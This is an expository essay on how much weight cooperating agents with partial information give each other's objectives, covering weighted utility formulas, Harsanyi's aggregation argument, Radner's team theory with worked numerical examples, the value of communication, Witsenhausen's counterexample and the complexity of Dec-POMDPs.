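# How much weight cooperating agents with partial information should give to each other's objectives

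## What it means to weigh another agent's objective

Programs, robots, firms and people often work towards a shared goal while each sees only part of the situation. Each agent has to decide how much weight to give the others' gains relative to its own, and it usually knows those gains only roughly. Suppose an agent has time for only one of two jobs. An outside job is worth 4 to the agent and nothing to anyone else. A job for a colleague is worth 3 to the agent and perhaps 7 to the colleague, whose situation the agent cannot see. If the agent considers only its own gain, it takes the outside job. If the other job would in fact have been worth 7 to the colleague, the pair gets a total of 4 instead of 10.

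In *How Cooperative Should I Be?*, Zhang, Lesser and Wagner (2002) model this kind of choice with three software agents. A hardware producer earns 3 for supplying parts to a computer producer, and outside customers offer it other work worth between 2 and 10. The computer producer makes a profit of 14 on each finished computer, and the model attributes 7 of that to the hardware and 7 to the shipping. But a computer earns nothing unless it is shipped, and the hardware producer does not know whether the transport agent will take the shipping job, so the 7 is an estimate that could be wrong.

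### Basic terms

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Researchers who study learning agents mostly call it reward or payoff. Team welfare is the sum of all the agents' utilities, which is 10 for the colleague's job and 4 for the outside job. Private information is what one agent observes and the others do not, such as the offers on the hardware producer's desk this morning. Common information is what all the agents know and know that the others know, such as the standing price of 3 in the long-term contract.

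A policy is a rule for how an agent acts given what it has observed, such as "supply the colleague unless an outside job pays more than 6". In formal models, a policy can also involve chance. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a probability for each action in each state of the world. When agents see only part of the state, the probabilities depend on what they observe instead. The survey reserves "cooperative" for settings in which every agent has the same reward function, and calls settings with no restriction on the rewards "mixed". The hardware producer and its colleague start out in a mixed setting.

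An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better on its own objective by changing only its own policy. It need not be good for the team, even when every agent cares only about the team. Suppose two agents earn the team 10 by loading van A together, 6 by loading van B together, and 0 by splitting up. If both are at van B, neither can improve the result by moving to A alone, so staying at B is an equilibrium. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) gives the general version of this point for agents who share roads or links that slow down with use. When all agents care only about total delay, the equilibria are the outcomes that no single change of route can improve, and a better outcome may still exist that needs several changes at once.

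### The weighted objective

The simplest way to write down how much an agent cares about the others is a single number, the cooperation weight k:

V_i = u_i + k × (sum of the others' estimated utilities)

Here u_i is agent i's own utility and V_i is what it tries to maximize. The agent is self-interested at k = 0 and fully cooperative at k = 1, where it values everyone's utility as much as its own. Values in between represent partial cooperation. With the numbers above, the colleague's job scores 3 + 7k, which beats an outside job worth 4 when k exceeds 1/7 and one worth 9 when k exceeds 6/7. An agent at k = 1/2 therefore turns down the job worth 4 but accepts the one worth 9, although the team would have had 10 from the colleague's job.

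A selfless agent gives its own utility no weight, so no finite k describes it. It would give up an outside job worth 9 to bring a colleague a gain of 1, which a fully cooperative agent would refuse because the team would be worse off. Zhang and colleagues call this attitude "accommodative" and distinguish it from the cooperative one. Values of k above 1 lie between full cooperation and selflessness, and negative values describe spite.

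Team welfare does not include k. Zhang and colleagues treat the satisfaction that an agent draws from a colleague's gain as "virtual" utility and leave it out when they add up the society's welfare. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, likewise judge outcomes by the original costs, not the costs that altruistic players perceive. They also have each agent count only the others' direct costs, so that concern for third parties is not counted twice. Without these two conventions, a designer could raise a team's measured welfare by raising k, even if no agent acted differently.

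### Converting between notations

Different literatures use different formulas for the same attitude, so their parameter values can't be compared directly. Dividing the coefficient on another agent's utility by the coefficient on one's own converts them to a common scale, because multiplying a whole objective by a positive number does not change any choice.

Chen and colleagues, *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* and *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) all mix an agent's own cost with the sum of everyone's costs, its own included. In (1−λ) × own + λ × team sum, the agent's own cost appears in both terms and its coefficients add up to 1, so k, the weight on others relative to the agent itself, equals λ. If the second term covers only the others, as in a model by Caragiannis and co-authors that Chen and colleagues discuss, the own coefficient stays at 1−ξ and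 k = ξ/(1−ξ). A setting of 0.5 therefore gives k = 0.5 in the first form but k = 1, or full cooperation, in the second. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) gives each player its own payoff plus a multiple α of team welfare, so k = α/(1+α), which approaches 1 only as α grows without limit. Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, put one weight on the agent's own utility and another on its estimates of the others' utilities.

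Agents can also trade actual shares of their rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With two agents, this gives the other's reward a weight of k = (1−s)/s relative to one's own. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1, while cooperating gives the other player 3, so cooperating is the better choice when 3k > 1, or k > 1/3. Willis and colleagues find the tipping point at s = 3/4, which is equivalent to k = 1/3.

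| Objective | Cooperation weight k | Setting for k = 1/3 | Setting for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1−λ) × own + λ × team sum | λ | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1 |
| (1−ξ) × own + ξ × sum of others | ξ/(1−ξ) | ξ = 1/4 | ξ = 1/2 |
| own + α × team sum | α/(1+α) | α = 1/2 | out of reach |
| a × own + b × sum of others | b/a | 0.75 : 0.25 | 0.5 : 0.5 |
| keep s, give away the rest (two agents) | (1−s)/s | s = 3/4 | s = 1/2 |

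With n agents, the last line becomes k = (1−s)/((n−1)s), because each agent splits the reward it gives away equally among the n−1 others. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme with groups of up to seven agents, where full cooperation corresponds to s = 1/n. At a fixed s, k falls as the group grows, so an agent that keeps a quarter of its reward has k = 3 in a pair and k = 1/2 in a group of seven.

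Reward shares and weights on estimates give the same ranking of options when the agent knows what the others gain, but the rankings can differ when it does not. A share in a colleague's reward depends on what the colleague actually received, so the agent can learn from it. An agent that only weights its own estimate may never find out that the estimate was wrong.

### Why the utilities need a common scale

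The weighted objective comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi proposed that a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and Hogg and Jennings took their decision rule for agents from his work. His argument for adding utilities, rather than multiplying them or considering only the worst-off person, needs two premises. The first is that each person's evaluations and the group's follow expected utility theory, which ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. The second is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and it is better for the group if it is better for someone.

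*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the proof with an example. Ann would like an apple and Bob a strawberry, and the worst either can get is a coconut. In a joint lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In a split lottery, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Either lottery gives each of them an even chance of the fruit they like, so neither has a reason to prefer one, and the two lotteries are equally good for the group. If two coconuts have a value of zero, the joint lottery is worth half the value of satisfying both, and the split lottery is worth half the value of satisfying Ann alone plus half the value of satisfying Bob alone. The value of satisfying both therefore equals the sum of the two separate values. Where only Ann's fruit is at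 stake, the group's ranking must follow hers, so the value of satisfying her alone is her own utility times a fixed weight.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can always build the weights into the scales. Doubling Bob's weight has the same effect as halving the units of his utilities. The same holds for k. If the colleague reports its gain as 14 small units instead of 7 large ones, an agent with k = 1/2 behaves exactly as it would with k = 1 and the large units. Fixing k therefore does not fix how much the colleague's objective counts if each agent can choose its own units.

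Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing utility differences from comparing utility levels. Summing people's utilities requires comparing only differences, such as whether a concert ticket would please one friend more than another, so the zero point of each person's scale can lie anywhere. A rule that favours the worst-off member requires comparing levels to identify that member. Harsanyi accepts that people often get interpersonal comparisons wrong but denies that this makes them meaningless. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that they have no meaning, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to neoclassical economics.

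The dispute matters less for engineered agents, because the designer can often supply the scale. Hogg and Jennings simulate firefighting in a park, where each agent's utility depends on the land it loses to fire, and they explicitly assume that these utilities are comparable. Zhang and colleagues give all three of their agents the same utility curve for money. Willis and colleagues' reward transfers require a currency that every agent values equally. Comparison is harder when the agents belong to different owners, because each owner writes its own utility function and may gain by exaggerating it. Zhang and colleagues assume honest reports, a strong assumption in that setting.

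Harsanyi's argument also has philosophical critics, who reject one of its premises or doubt that the numbers in the sum measure anyone's well-being. A more practical limit for a team with partial information is that the coin in the proof has the same odds for everybody, whereas agents with private information will often put different probabilities on the same event. The theorem supports adding up the utilities, but it doesn't show how an agent should estimate a utility it cannot see.

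### Three meanings of "partial cooperation"

Weighing another agent's objective can mean giving it a weight below 1, which is how Zhang and colleagues define it. The agent discounts every other agent's gain by the same factor, however well it knows that gain, and always acts to secure the gain if it is large enough.

Weighing another agent's objective can also mean cooperating above a personal minimum. The agent picks whatever is best for the team among the options that give the agent itself at least a set amount. With a minimum of 3.5, it refuses the colleague's job, which gives it 3, even if the colleague would gain 700. With a minimum of 2, it behaves like a fully cooperative agent in the same choice. No single k reproduces this pattern. The rule suits agents with a budget to meet or an owner to satisfy.

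An agent that discounts an uncertain estimate of a colleague's gain can look like one that gives the colleague's objective less weight. Suppose a job is worth 3 to the agent and has a one-half probability of gaining the colleague 7, and otherwise nothing. The colleague's expected gain is 3.5, so a fully cooperative agent values the job at 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. An agent that weights the colleague's gain by k = 1/2 but treats the 7 as certain also values it at 6.5. An observer cannot tell the two agents apart from this choice alone. Now suppose both agents learn that the colleague will certainly gain 7, and an outside job is worth 8 to the agent and nothing to the colleague. The fully cooperative agent now values the colleague's job at 10 and takes it. The agent with k = 1/2 still values it at 6.5 and takes the outside job, which leaves the team with 2 less.

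Confusing the two can also lead a designer to discount twice. If the agent halves the 7 because it is doubtful, and then halves it again because someone has set k to 1/2 "to allow for uncertainty", the job scores 4.75. The agent then chooses an outside job worth 5, and the team loses 1.5 on average. Zhang and colleagues' argument for partial cooperation within a single organisation encourages this mistake. They reason that no agent can have a complete and current view of everybody's utilities, so the organisation may do better with agents that are less than fully cooperative. But an agent with an incomplete view should respond by estimating carefully. A lower weight can substitute when the agent cannot do this, for instance when the figures it receives are too high by a constant factor, but it also shrinks the reliable figures.

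Some authors use "partial cooperation" to describe behaviour, not an attitude. Willis and colleagues (2025) use it for players in a public goods game who contribute only part of their money. Players may do this at several different weights on each other's objectives, depending on what the contributions earn.

A designer chooses the weight k fairly late. The designer first has to write down what each agent knows and what the team wants, including the scale for adding utilities, and then find out whether anyone can compute the best joint plan. If the agents can follow such a plan, a weight may add little. Otherwise the designer sets k together with a rule for estimating the others' gains, and checks both when resources are scarce, when outside offers are tempting, when partners are selfish, and when every agent uses the same weight. Agents that learn also need a reward they can learn from and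 policies that run on local observations, and they may later have to work with partners they never trained with. The designer tests the finished team after all these steps.

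## Write down who knows what and what the team wants

The economist Jacob Marschak began his mathematical study of organisations with the team, which *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) calls "a particularly simple form of organization". The members of a team share one goal but control different actions and observe different things. Members of a real organisation usually have different goals too. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) explains that Marschak and Roy Radner, whose book *Economic Theory of Teams* appeared in 1972, left that difference out, and that assuming a common goal keeps the mathematics tractable. The assumption also lets a designer isolate the effect of partial information, because conflicting goals cannot be the reason the agents fall short.

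### Stating the problem

To state a team problem, the designer writes down:

- the possible states of the world and their probabilities, on which all the agents agree;
- each agent's signal, meaning what it observes in each state;
- the actions open to each agent;
- one payoff for the whole team, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions.

The team then chooses one policy γ_i for each agent, from its signal y_i to its action, so as to maximise

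E[ w(γ_1(y_1), …, γ_n(y_n), ω) ]

Here ω is the state, w is the team's payoff, and E is the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. The agents choose their policies together in advance, and each then applies its own without seeing the others' signals.

*A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (De Waal and van Schuppen, 2000) studies a team of two agents with three equally likely states. Agent 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and agent 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Each agent has two possible observations, so the team's complete plan has four actions, while two fully informed agents could use six. Agent 1 has to act the same way in states 1 and 2. If an action would help in state 2 but do damage in state 1, the team has to weigh the benefit against the damage when it writes the plan.

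The designer turns the hardware producer's choice in Zhang and colleagues' model into a team problem by assigning a probability to the transport agent taking the shipping job and adding up the three agents' utilities. The designer then looks for a policy that uses only what the producer sees, such as a threshold for outside offers.

The designer can often choose the signals too. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (Radner, 1959) includes choosing what to observe in the theory's central problem, along with choosing decision rules.

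The cooperation weight does not appear in this statement. If w is team welfare, every agent in a team problem is fully cooperative, with k = 1.

### Improving one agent at a time

Searching through all combinations of policies is hard, so one shortcut is to improve one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. When no change to a single agent's policy helps any more, the policies are person-by-person optimal, which is the same as being an equilibrium among agents who share one payoff. Such a team may still do much worse than it could, like the two agents stuck at van B.

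Suppose two agents have to lift a long crate, one at each end. Each can leave its end on the floor (height 0) or raise it by a metre (height 1). If they choose heights a1 and a2, the team's loss is 4 × (a1 − a2)², a penalty for tilting the crate, plus (a1 + a2 − 2)², a penalty for not lifting it fully.

| Loss | Agent 2 leaves its end down | Agent 2 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 leaves its end down | 4 | 5 |
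| Agent 1 lifts | 5 | 0 |

The loss is 4 when both ends are on the floor. An agent that lifts alone tilts the crate and raises the loss to 5, so leaving it on the floor is person-by-person optimal, even though lifting together would bring the loss to zero. Both agents already care only about the team, so changing their attitude towards each other will not help.

The trap disappears if the agents can lift by any amount. Starting from the floor, agent 1's best move is to raise its end by 0.4 metres, which lowers the loss from 4 to 3.2. Agent 2's best move is then to raise its end by 0.64 metres, which lowers the loss to about 1.15. If they keep taking turns, both ends approach one metre, the team optimum.

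### Radner's theorem

Radner's *Team Decision Problems* (1962), which began as a discussion paper by Radner and Marschak (1955), gives general conditions under which improving one agent at a time is enough. In Ui's restatement, the team's payoff must be a concave and differentiable function of the actions in every state, leaving aside states of probability zero. Concave means that the payoff at the midpoint between two sets of actions is at least the average of the payoffs at the two ends. The expected payoff must have an upper limit. It must also be finite at the policies in question and stay finite when each agent changes its policy slightly, which Radner called local finiteness. If all these conditions hold and no agent can gain, to first order, from a small change in its action after any signal, the policies are optimal for the team.

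If a better set of policies exists, all the agents can move a small part of the way towards it. Because the payoff is concave, it starts to rise at once. Because the payoff is also differentiable, the effect of a small joint move is the sum of the effects of the individual moves, so at least one agent could have improved on the original policies by changing its own policy alone.

Both conditions matter. The crate with only two heights breaks the first, because there is no "small part of the way" between the floor and one metre. The second fails if the heights can vary freely but the loss is twice the tilt plus the shortfall, 2 × |a1 − a2| + |a1 + a2 − 2|. Raising both ends by a small h lowers this loss by 2h, while raising one end alone increases it by h. The agents are stuck on the floor again because the loss has creases, even though it has no dips or hills. Radner showed by example that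 linear programming can directly find the optimal rules for payoffs built from flat pieces, like this one.

Many engineering problems have discrete actions. De Waal and van Schuppen were motivated by networked computers that each decide whether to run a task or pass it on, and they point out that Radner's theorem does not cover such choices. For a class of two-agent problems, they replace convexity of the cost with multimodularity, a related property of functions on whole numbers. A person-by-person optimal plan for these problems may still not be the best one, but they can tell in which direction to look for the best.

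Local finiteness is hard to check, and Radner's theorem fails in some applications because of it, as *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) points out. Krainak, Speyer and Marcus gave a weaker condition in 1982. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) combines the two results and adds that the optimum is unique if the loss is strictly convex, meaning it has no flat stretches where several plans could tie.

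The theorem is easiest to use when the payoff is quadratic and the uncertainty is Gaussian (normally distributed). Write the payoff as

−Σ q_ij a_i a_j + 2 Σ t_i a_i

where the q's are fixed and symmetric numbers that make the payoff strictly concave, and the t's are unknown quantities that have a joint normal distribution with the signals. The optimal policies then solve one equation for each agent i:

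Σ_j q_ij E[a_j | y_i] = E[t_i | y_i]

The left side contains the actions that agent i expects, including its own, and the right side is its best estimate of its own t. When the variables are normally distributed, the best estimate is a linear function of the signal. If the others use linear rules, agent i's best rule is linear too. Radner proved that the optimum is unique and linear, so the designer only has to find a few coefficients. *Communication and Influence* traces a standard model in the study of contracts and organisations to this part of team theory.

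### A worked example

Two agents have to deliver a total amount θ between them. They choose a1 and a2, and the team's loss is

(a1 + a2 − θ)² + a1² + a2²

The first term penalises missing the target, and the other two penalise effort. The target is θ = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent 1 sees only x1, and agent 2 sees only x2. If neither agent acts, the loss is θ², which averages 2.

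Multiplying out gives 2a1² + 2a2² + 2a1a2 − 2θ(a1 + a2) + θ², so the q's are 2 for each agent's own action and 1 across agents, and both t's equal θ. The equation for agent 1 is

2a1 + E[a2 | x1] = E[θ | x1] = x1

Agent 1's signal contains no information about x2, so if agent 2 uses a linear rule without a constant, agent 1 expects a2 to average zero. Its best action is then a1 = x1/2, and by symmetry a2 = x2/2. The team misses the target by (x1 + x2)/2. This miss adds 1/2 to the expected loss and effort adds another 1/2, for a total of 1.

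If both agents saw both numbers, each would deliver θ/3 and the expected loss would be 2/3. Suppose a designer works out this central plan and tells each agent to follow it using its own best estimate of θ. Agent 1's best estimate is x1, so it delivers x1/3, and the expected loss is 2 × (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 10/9, or about 1.11. That is worse than the best separate rules, although each agent has estimated θ correctly. In the central plan, each agent covers a third of x1, but when only agent 1 sees x1, nobody covers agent 2's third.

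| What the agents know and do | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 2 |
| Each carries out its part of the central plan on its own estimate, x_i/3 | 1.11 |
| Each uses the best separate rule, x_i/2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 tells agent 2 what it saw | 0.83 |
| Both tell each other | 0.67 |

### The value of communication

The value of communication is how much the expected loss falls when agents share what they have seen and adjust their policies. In the example, full sharing lowers the loss from 1 to 2/3, so it is worth 1/3. If only agent 1 reports, its own best action becomes x1/3, because agent 2 can now also cover part of x1, and agent 2 delivers x1/3 + x2/2. The loss is then 5/6, so each of the two messages is worth 1/6. If sending a message adds 0.2 to the loss, the team should send neither.

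Messages are worth less when the signals are correlated, because each agent can already guess part of what the other knows. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 1/2, the best separate rule is a_i = 0.6x_i, with a loss of 1.2, and sharing the signals lowers the loss to 1. The value of communication falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

The same calculation helps decide who should observe what. If both agents watched x1 and neither watched x2, the loss would be 4/3, so this team does better when its members look at different things. Ui reports a general result by the economist Jacques Crémer, who compared teams whose members all have the same information with teams whose members have independent information. He found that shared information is better if and only if the agents' actions are complements, meaning that when one agent does more, the other should do more too. The actions are complements when the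 two agents lift the crate, but substitutes in the delivery example, since whatever one agent delivers the other does not have to.

A team may not need to share everything. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) models an organisation in which one manager allocates scarce resources to several enterprises. A single exchange of prices and demands does as well as giving the resource manager complete information and telling the enterprise managers about the supplies. With many enterprises, it comes close to the full optimum. The result depends heavily on quadratic production functions. The enterprise managers' best decisions also do not maximise their own profits at any common price, so a designer who passed on such a price and told each manager to maximise profit would miss the team optimum.

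Apart from the resources it uses, extra information cannot hurt a team, because the members can agree to ignore it. Ui notes that this guarantee fails when individuals have different goals. A designer who adds a channel between agents with k below 1 should therefore check that it improves the outcome.

### Partial information and the cooperation weight

In the best set of policies for a team, each agent maximises the full expected team payoff, given its own information and the others' policies. If an agent could raise that payoff by acting differently after some signal, changing its policy for that signal would improve the whole plan, so the plan could not have been the best. This holds even without Radner's conditions. An agent with k = 1 therefore has no reason to depart from the best plan, however little it sees, and partial information alone does not justify a k below 1.

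We can see the effect of a lower k in the delivery example by having each agent bear half of the penalty for missing the target and all of its own effort. Agent i's best rule is then (1+k)/(3+k) × x_i. At k = 1 this is x_i/2 and the team's loss is 1. The loss rises to 1.02 at k = 1/2 and 1.11 at k = 0, and it is also higher, at 1.04, when k = 2. In this example, a moderate error in the weight raises the loss only slightly, and by less than the lack of communication does.

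Ui's work explains how the less cooperative agents behave. Some groups with different goals act exactly like a team with some other common payoff, called a potential. In his example of a firm, each of n members receives an equal share of the firm's output and pays its own costs, and they act like a team that values output at only 1/n of its worth. The delivery agents at k = 0 likewise act like a team that gives the missed target half its true weight. Radner's theorem applies to such a group, but the optimum it guarantees is for the potential rather than the true objective.

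At k = 0 the delivery agents use the rule x_i/3, in which case the designer should raise k. Agents who apply the central plan to their own estimates use the same rule, but for them the designer should rewrite the plan for separate information. Fully cooperative agents who believe that effort costs twice as much as it does would also use it, and then the designer should correct the payoff.

Agents should account for noisy signals in their estimates rather than by lowering k. Suppose agent i's reading is x_i plus an independent error with variance 1. Its best estimate of x_i is half its reading, and with k = 1 it acts on half of that estimate, so it delivers a quarter of its reading. The expected loss is 1.5. If agents took their readings at face value and delivered half of them, the loss would be 2, no better than doing nothing. If they used the correct estimate but lowered k to 0, the loss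 would rise from 1.5 to about 1.56.

Different goals can cause inefficiency even without uncertainty. In *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory* (Radner, 1989), two partners produce R for each unit of input, split the output equally, and each pay q times the square of their own input. Because each partner receives only half of what its input produces, it supplies R/(4q) in equilibrium, half the efficient R/(2q). Total utility would be 4/3 as high with the efficient inputs. With a cooperation weight of k, each partner would supply (1+k)R/(4q), which is efficient at k = 1. But in the delivery example, the gap between 1 and 2/3 remains at k = 1, and only communication closes it.

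Differing goals and private information are harder to deal with together. If partners meet repeatedly and can see each other's inputs, patient ones can sustain the efficient inputs by threatening to return to the low ones. If inputs are hidden and chance affects the output, partners cannot easily tell laziness from bad luck, and Radner finds that patience no longer guarantees efficiency. The designer then also has to give the agents a reason to do what the team needs, which Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, describes as the subject of incentive theory.

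### What the argument assumes

The case for k = 1 assumes that every agent knows the team's payoff. An agent can be unsure of the state, as long as it has the right probabilities and knows what each outcome is worth to the others. If the computer producer's figure of 7 is a guess or an exaggeration, the hardware producer doesn't know the computer producer's true payoff.

Each agent must also know the others' rules. In the delivery example this matters little, because agent 2's action averages zero whatever agent 1 sees, so x1/2 is the best reply to any linear rule without a constant. It matters more with a correlation of 1/2, because agent 1 should then deliver 0.6x1 if its partner follows the team's plan but 0.75x1 if its partner does nothing.

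If several plans are equally good, the agents must agree on one. Without the effort costs, the delivery team could reach a loss of zero with a1 = x1 and a2 = x2, or with a1 = x1 + 5 and a2 = x2 − 5. If the two agents follow different plans, they miss the target by 5. This is a particular danger for agents who have never met.

Finally, someone has to compute the plan. For the delivery team, that meant solving one linear equation per agent. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Problems in which the team acts over time (Dec-POMDPs) are harder still. And when one agent's action affects what another sees, linear rules can fail to be optimal even with quadratic losses and normal noise, as in Witsenhausen's counterexample.

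## Check whether the best joint plan can be computed

The delivery team acts only once, but most teams act many times. Their early actions change the situation they face later, and each agent keeps collecting observations that the others do not see. The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

### The formal problem

Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, define a Dec-POMDP by listing:

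- the agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states, and the probability b(s) that the team starts in state s;
- a finite set of actions for each agent, where a joint action a consists of one action from each;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a finite set of observations for each agent, and the probability O(o | a, s′) that the agents receive the joint observation o after a has led to s′;
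- a reward R(s, a) for the team as a whole.

The designer also fixes the horizon h, which is the number of times the agents act. At each step every agent chooses an action, the team receives its reward, the state changes, and each agent gets its own observation. An agent's policy assigns an action to every history, meaning every sequence of observations the agent may have made so far. The designer looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward:

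E[ R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + … + R(s_(h−1), a_(h−1)) ]

An agent that follows a fixed deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so its history does not have to include those actions.

### Counting the policies

In DecTiger, a standard test problem, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before they open one. Each agent has 3 actions and 2 possible observations. With a horizon of 4, an agent acts after zero, one, two and three observations, so it can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories and has 3^15, or about 14 million, policies. That makes about 2 × 10^14 pairs of policies. A computer that evaluated a billion pairs a second would need a little over two days to try them all. With a horizon of 5, each agent has 31 histories, and the same computer would need about 12 trillion years.

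In general, an agent with m ≥ 2 possible observations has (m^h − 1)/(m − 1) histories over a horizon of h steps. This number is the exponent in the count of policies, so the count grows doubly exponentially with h.

The problem is hard because the agents do not share their observations. The number of policies alone would not make it hard. If the two agents told each other every observation before acting, they would have even more policies to choose from, 9^85, but they could find the best one with about 430,000 comparisons. They would start at the last step, pick the best of their 9 joint actions for each sequence of past joint actions and observations, and work backwards. Without sharing, an agent must act the same way in all situations it cannot tell apart. Its best action after one history then depends on what its partner does after many different histories, so the agents can no longer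 solve each step separately.

A single agent with partial information avoids this difficulty because it can replace its history with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Agents in a team have different histories, so their beliefs differ. Each must also predict its partners' actions, which depend on what those partners have seen.

### When an action also carries information

In the counterexample Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968, two agents act once each. In one case, the starting position x0 comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Agent 1 sees x0 and moves the position to x1, which adds 0.04 × (x1 − x0)² to the team's loss. Agent 2 sees x1 plus a normal error with variance 1 and has to guess x1. The squared error of the guess is also added to the loss.

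Although the losses are quadratic and the noise is normal, as in the delivery example, linear rules do poorly here, and the best pair has an expected loss of about 0.96. Agent 1 can instead use the position as a signal, moving it to 5 whenever x0 is positive and to −5 whenever x0 is negative. Agent 2 then only has to tell 5 from −5, which an error with variance 1 almost never prevents. The expected loss falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from agent 1's moves.

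Radner's theorem does not apply because agent 1's action changes agent 2's observation, so the loss is no longer convex in the policies. Suppose agent 2 always guesses 5 or −5, matching the sign of what it observes. If agent 1 moves to whichever of 5 and −5 has the same sign as x0, the loss is 0.40. If it moves to the one with the opposite sign, the loss is 3.6. The policy halfway between these two always moves to 0 and has a loss of 26.

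The best linear pair is also an equilibrium. If agent 2 uses a linear rule, agent 1 faces a quadratic loss, so its best reply is linear. Agent 2's best reply to a linear rule is also linear. Two agents who start with this pair and improve their rules one at a time will stay at 0.96.

### Why a single step can already be hard

Tsitsiklis and Athans proved in 1985 that computing the best joint plan is NP-hard for teams with finitely many signals and actions, even if the agents act only once and do not affect each other's signals. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes".

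Finding the best joint plan is at least as hard as deciding whether three colours are enough for a map, which is an NP-complete problem. In one example, two agents each see a country on a map and name one of three colours. The countries are chosen at random and are either the same or neighbours. The team loses 1 if the agents give the same country different colours or give neighbours the same colour. They can be sure of losing nothing if and only if three colours are enough for the map, so a planner that always found the best policies would also solve the colouring problem.

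Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. Agent 1 must decide which starting positions to move to the same place, and the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of starting positions.

### Why acting over time is harder still

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete with only two agents, as long as the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. For a Dec-POMDP, the proof is the joint policy, written as a table with an entry for every history. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

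Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a square floor, n tiles on each side, can be covered with tiles of certain types. Rules limit which types may lie next to each other, and one corner must have a particular type.

In the team problem, two places on the floor are drawn at random, one binary digit of their coordinates at a time. Agent 1 sees the digits of the first place and agent 2 those of the second. Each then names a tile. The reward is −1 if the two tiles break a rule or the agents name different tiles for the same place, and 0 otherwise. An agent's policy assigns a tile to every place, so it is a complete tiling. The team can achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

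Choosing the two places takes 4 × log2(n) steps. For a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 places, that is 40 steps, and doubling each side adds only four more. The state also stays small, because it records only whether the two places are the same or adjacent and whether the first is the corner, not the places themselves. A short Dec-POMDP can therefore contain a puzzle with more than a million squares.

As Bernstein and colleagues point out, no polynomial-time method can solve all such problems. This is proven and does not depend on the open question whether P equals NP. In the worst case, any method will most likely need doubly exponential time. Planning for one agent is easier:

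| Who plans, and what they observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state (MDP) | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent with partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete: exact methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Two or more agents with separate observations (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete: probably doubly exponential time in the worst case |

For the case in the first row, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a running time proportional to K⁴ if the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are all at most K. Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem remains NEXP-complete for three or more agents even if their observations, taken together, always reveal the state, so such teams do not belong in that row.

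Finding a joint policy within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-hard, a result Koops and colleagues credit to Rabinovich and co-authors (2003). A simple version of the argument uses the tiling problem, with the penalty for a mistake raised from 1 to n⁴, the number of equally likely pairs of places that chance can pick. If the puzzle has no solution, every joint policy fails for at least one pair, so its expected reward is −1 or lower. A planner that always came within 1/2 of the best value could therefore be used to determine whether a solution exists. This version does not show that rougher approximations are hard, because a margin of 1/2 is tiny compared with the penalty.

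### The cooperation weight does not remove the hardness

Every agent in a Dec-POMDP has k = 1 and knows the payoff, so the hardness does not come from selfishness or uncertainty about what the others want.

Lowering k does not remove the difficulty of finding the best joint plan. Suppose each agent's own utility in the tiling problem is half of the team's reward. Each agent then maximises (1 + k)/2 times the team's reward, so the best joint plan is the same, and equally hard to find, at k = 0, k = 1/2 and k = 1.

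A lower k can simplify an agent's calculation when its own utility depends only on its own part of the world. At k = 0, such an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem because it ignores its effects on the others. The team then loses any benefit of taking those effects into account.

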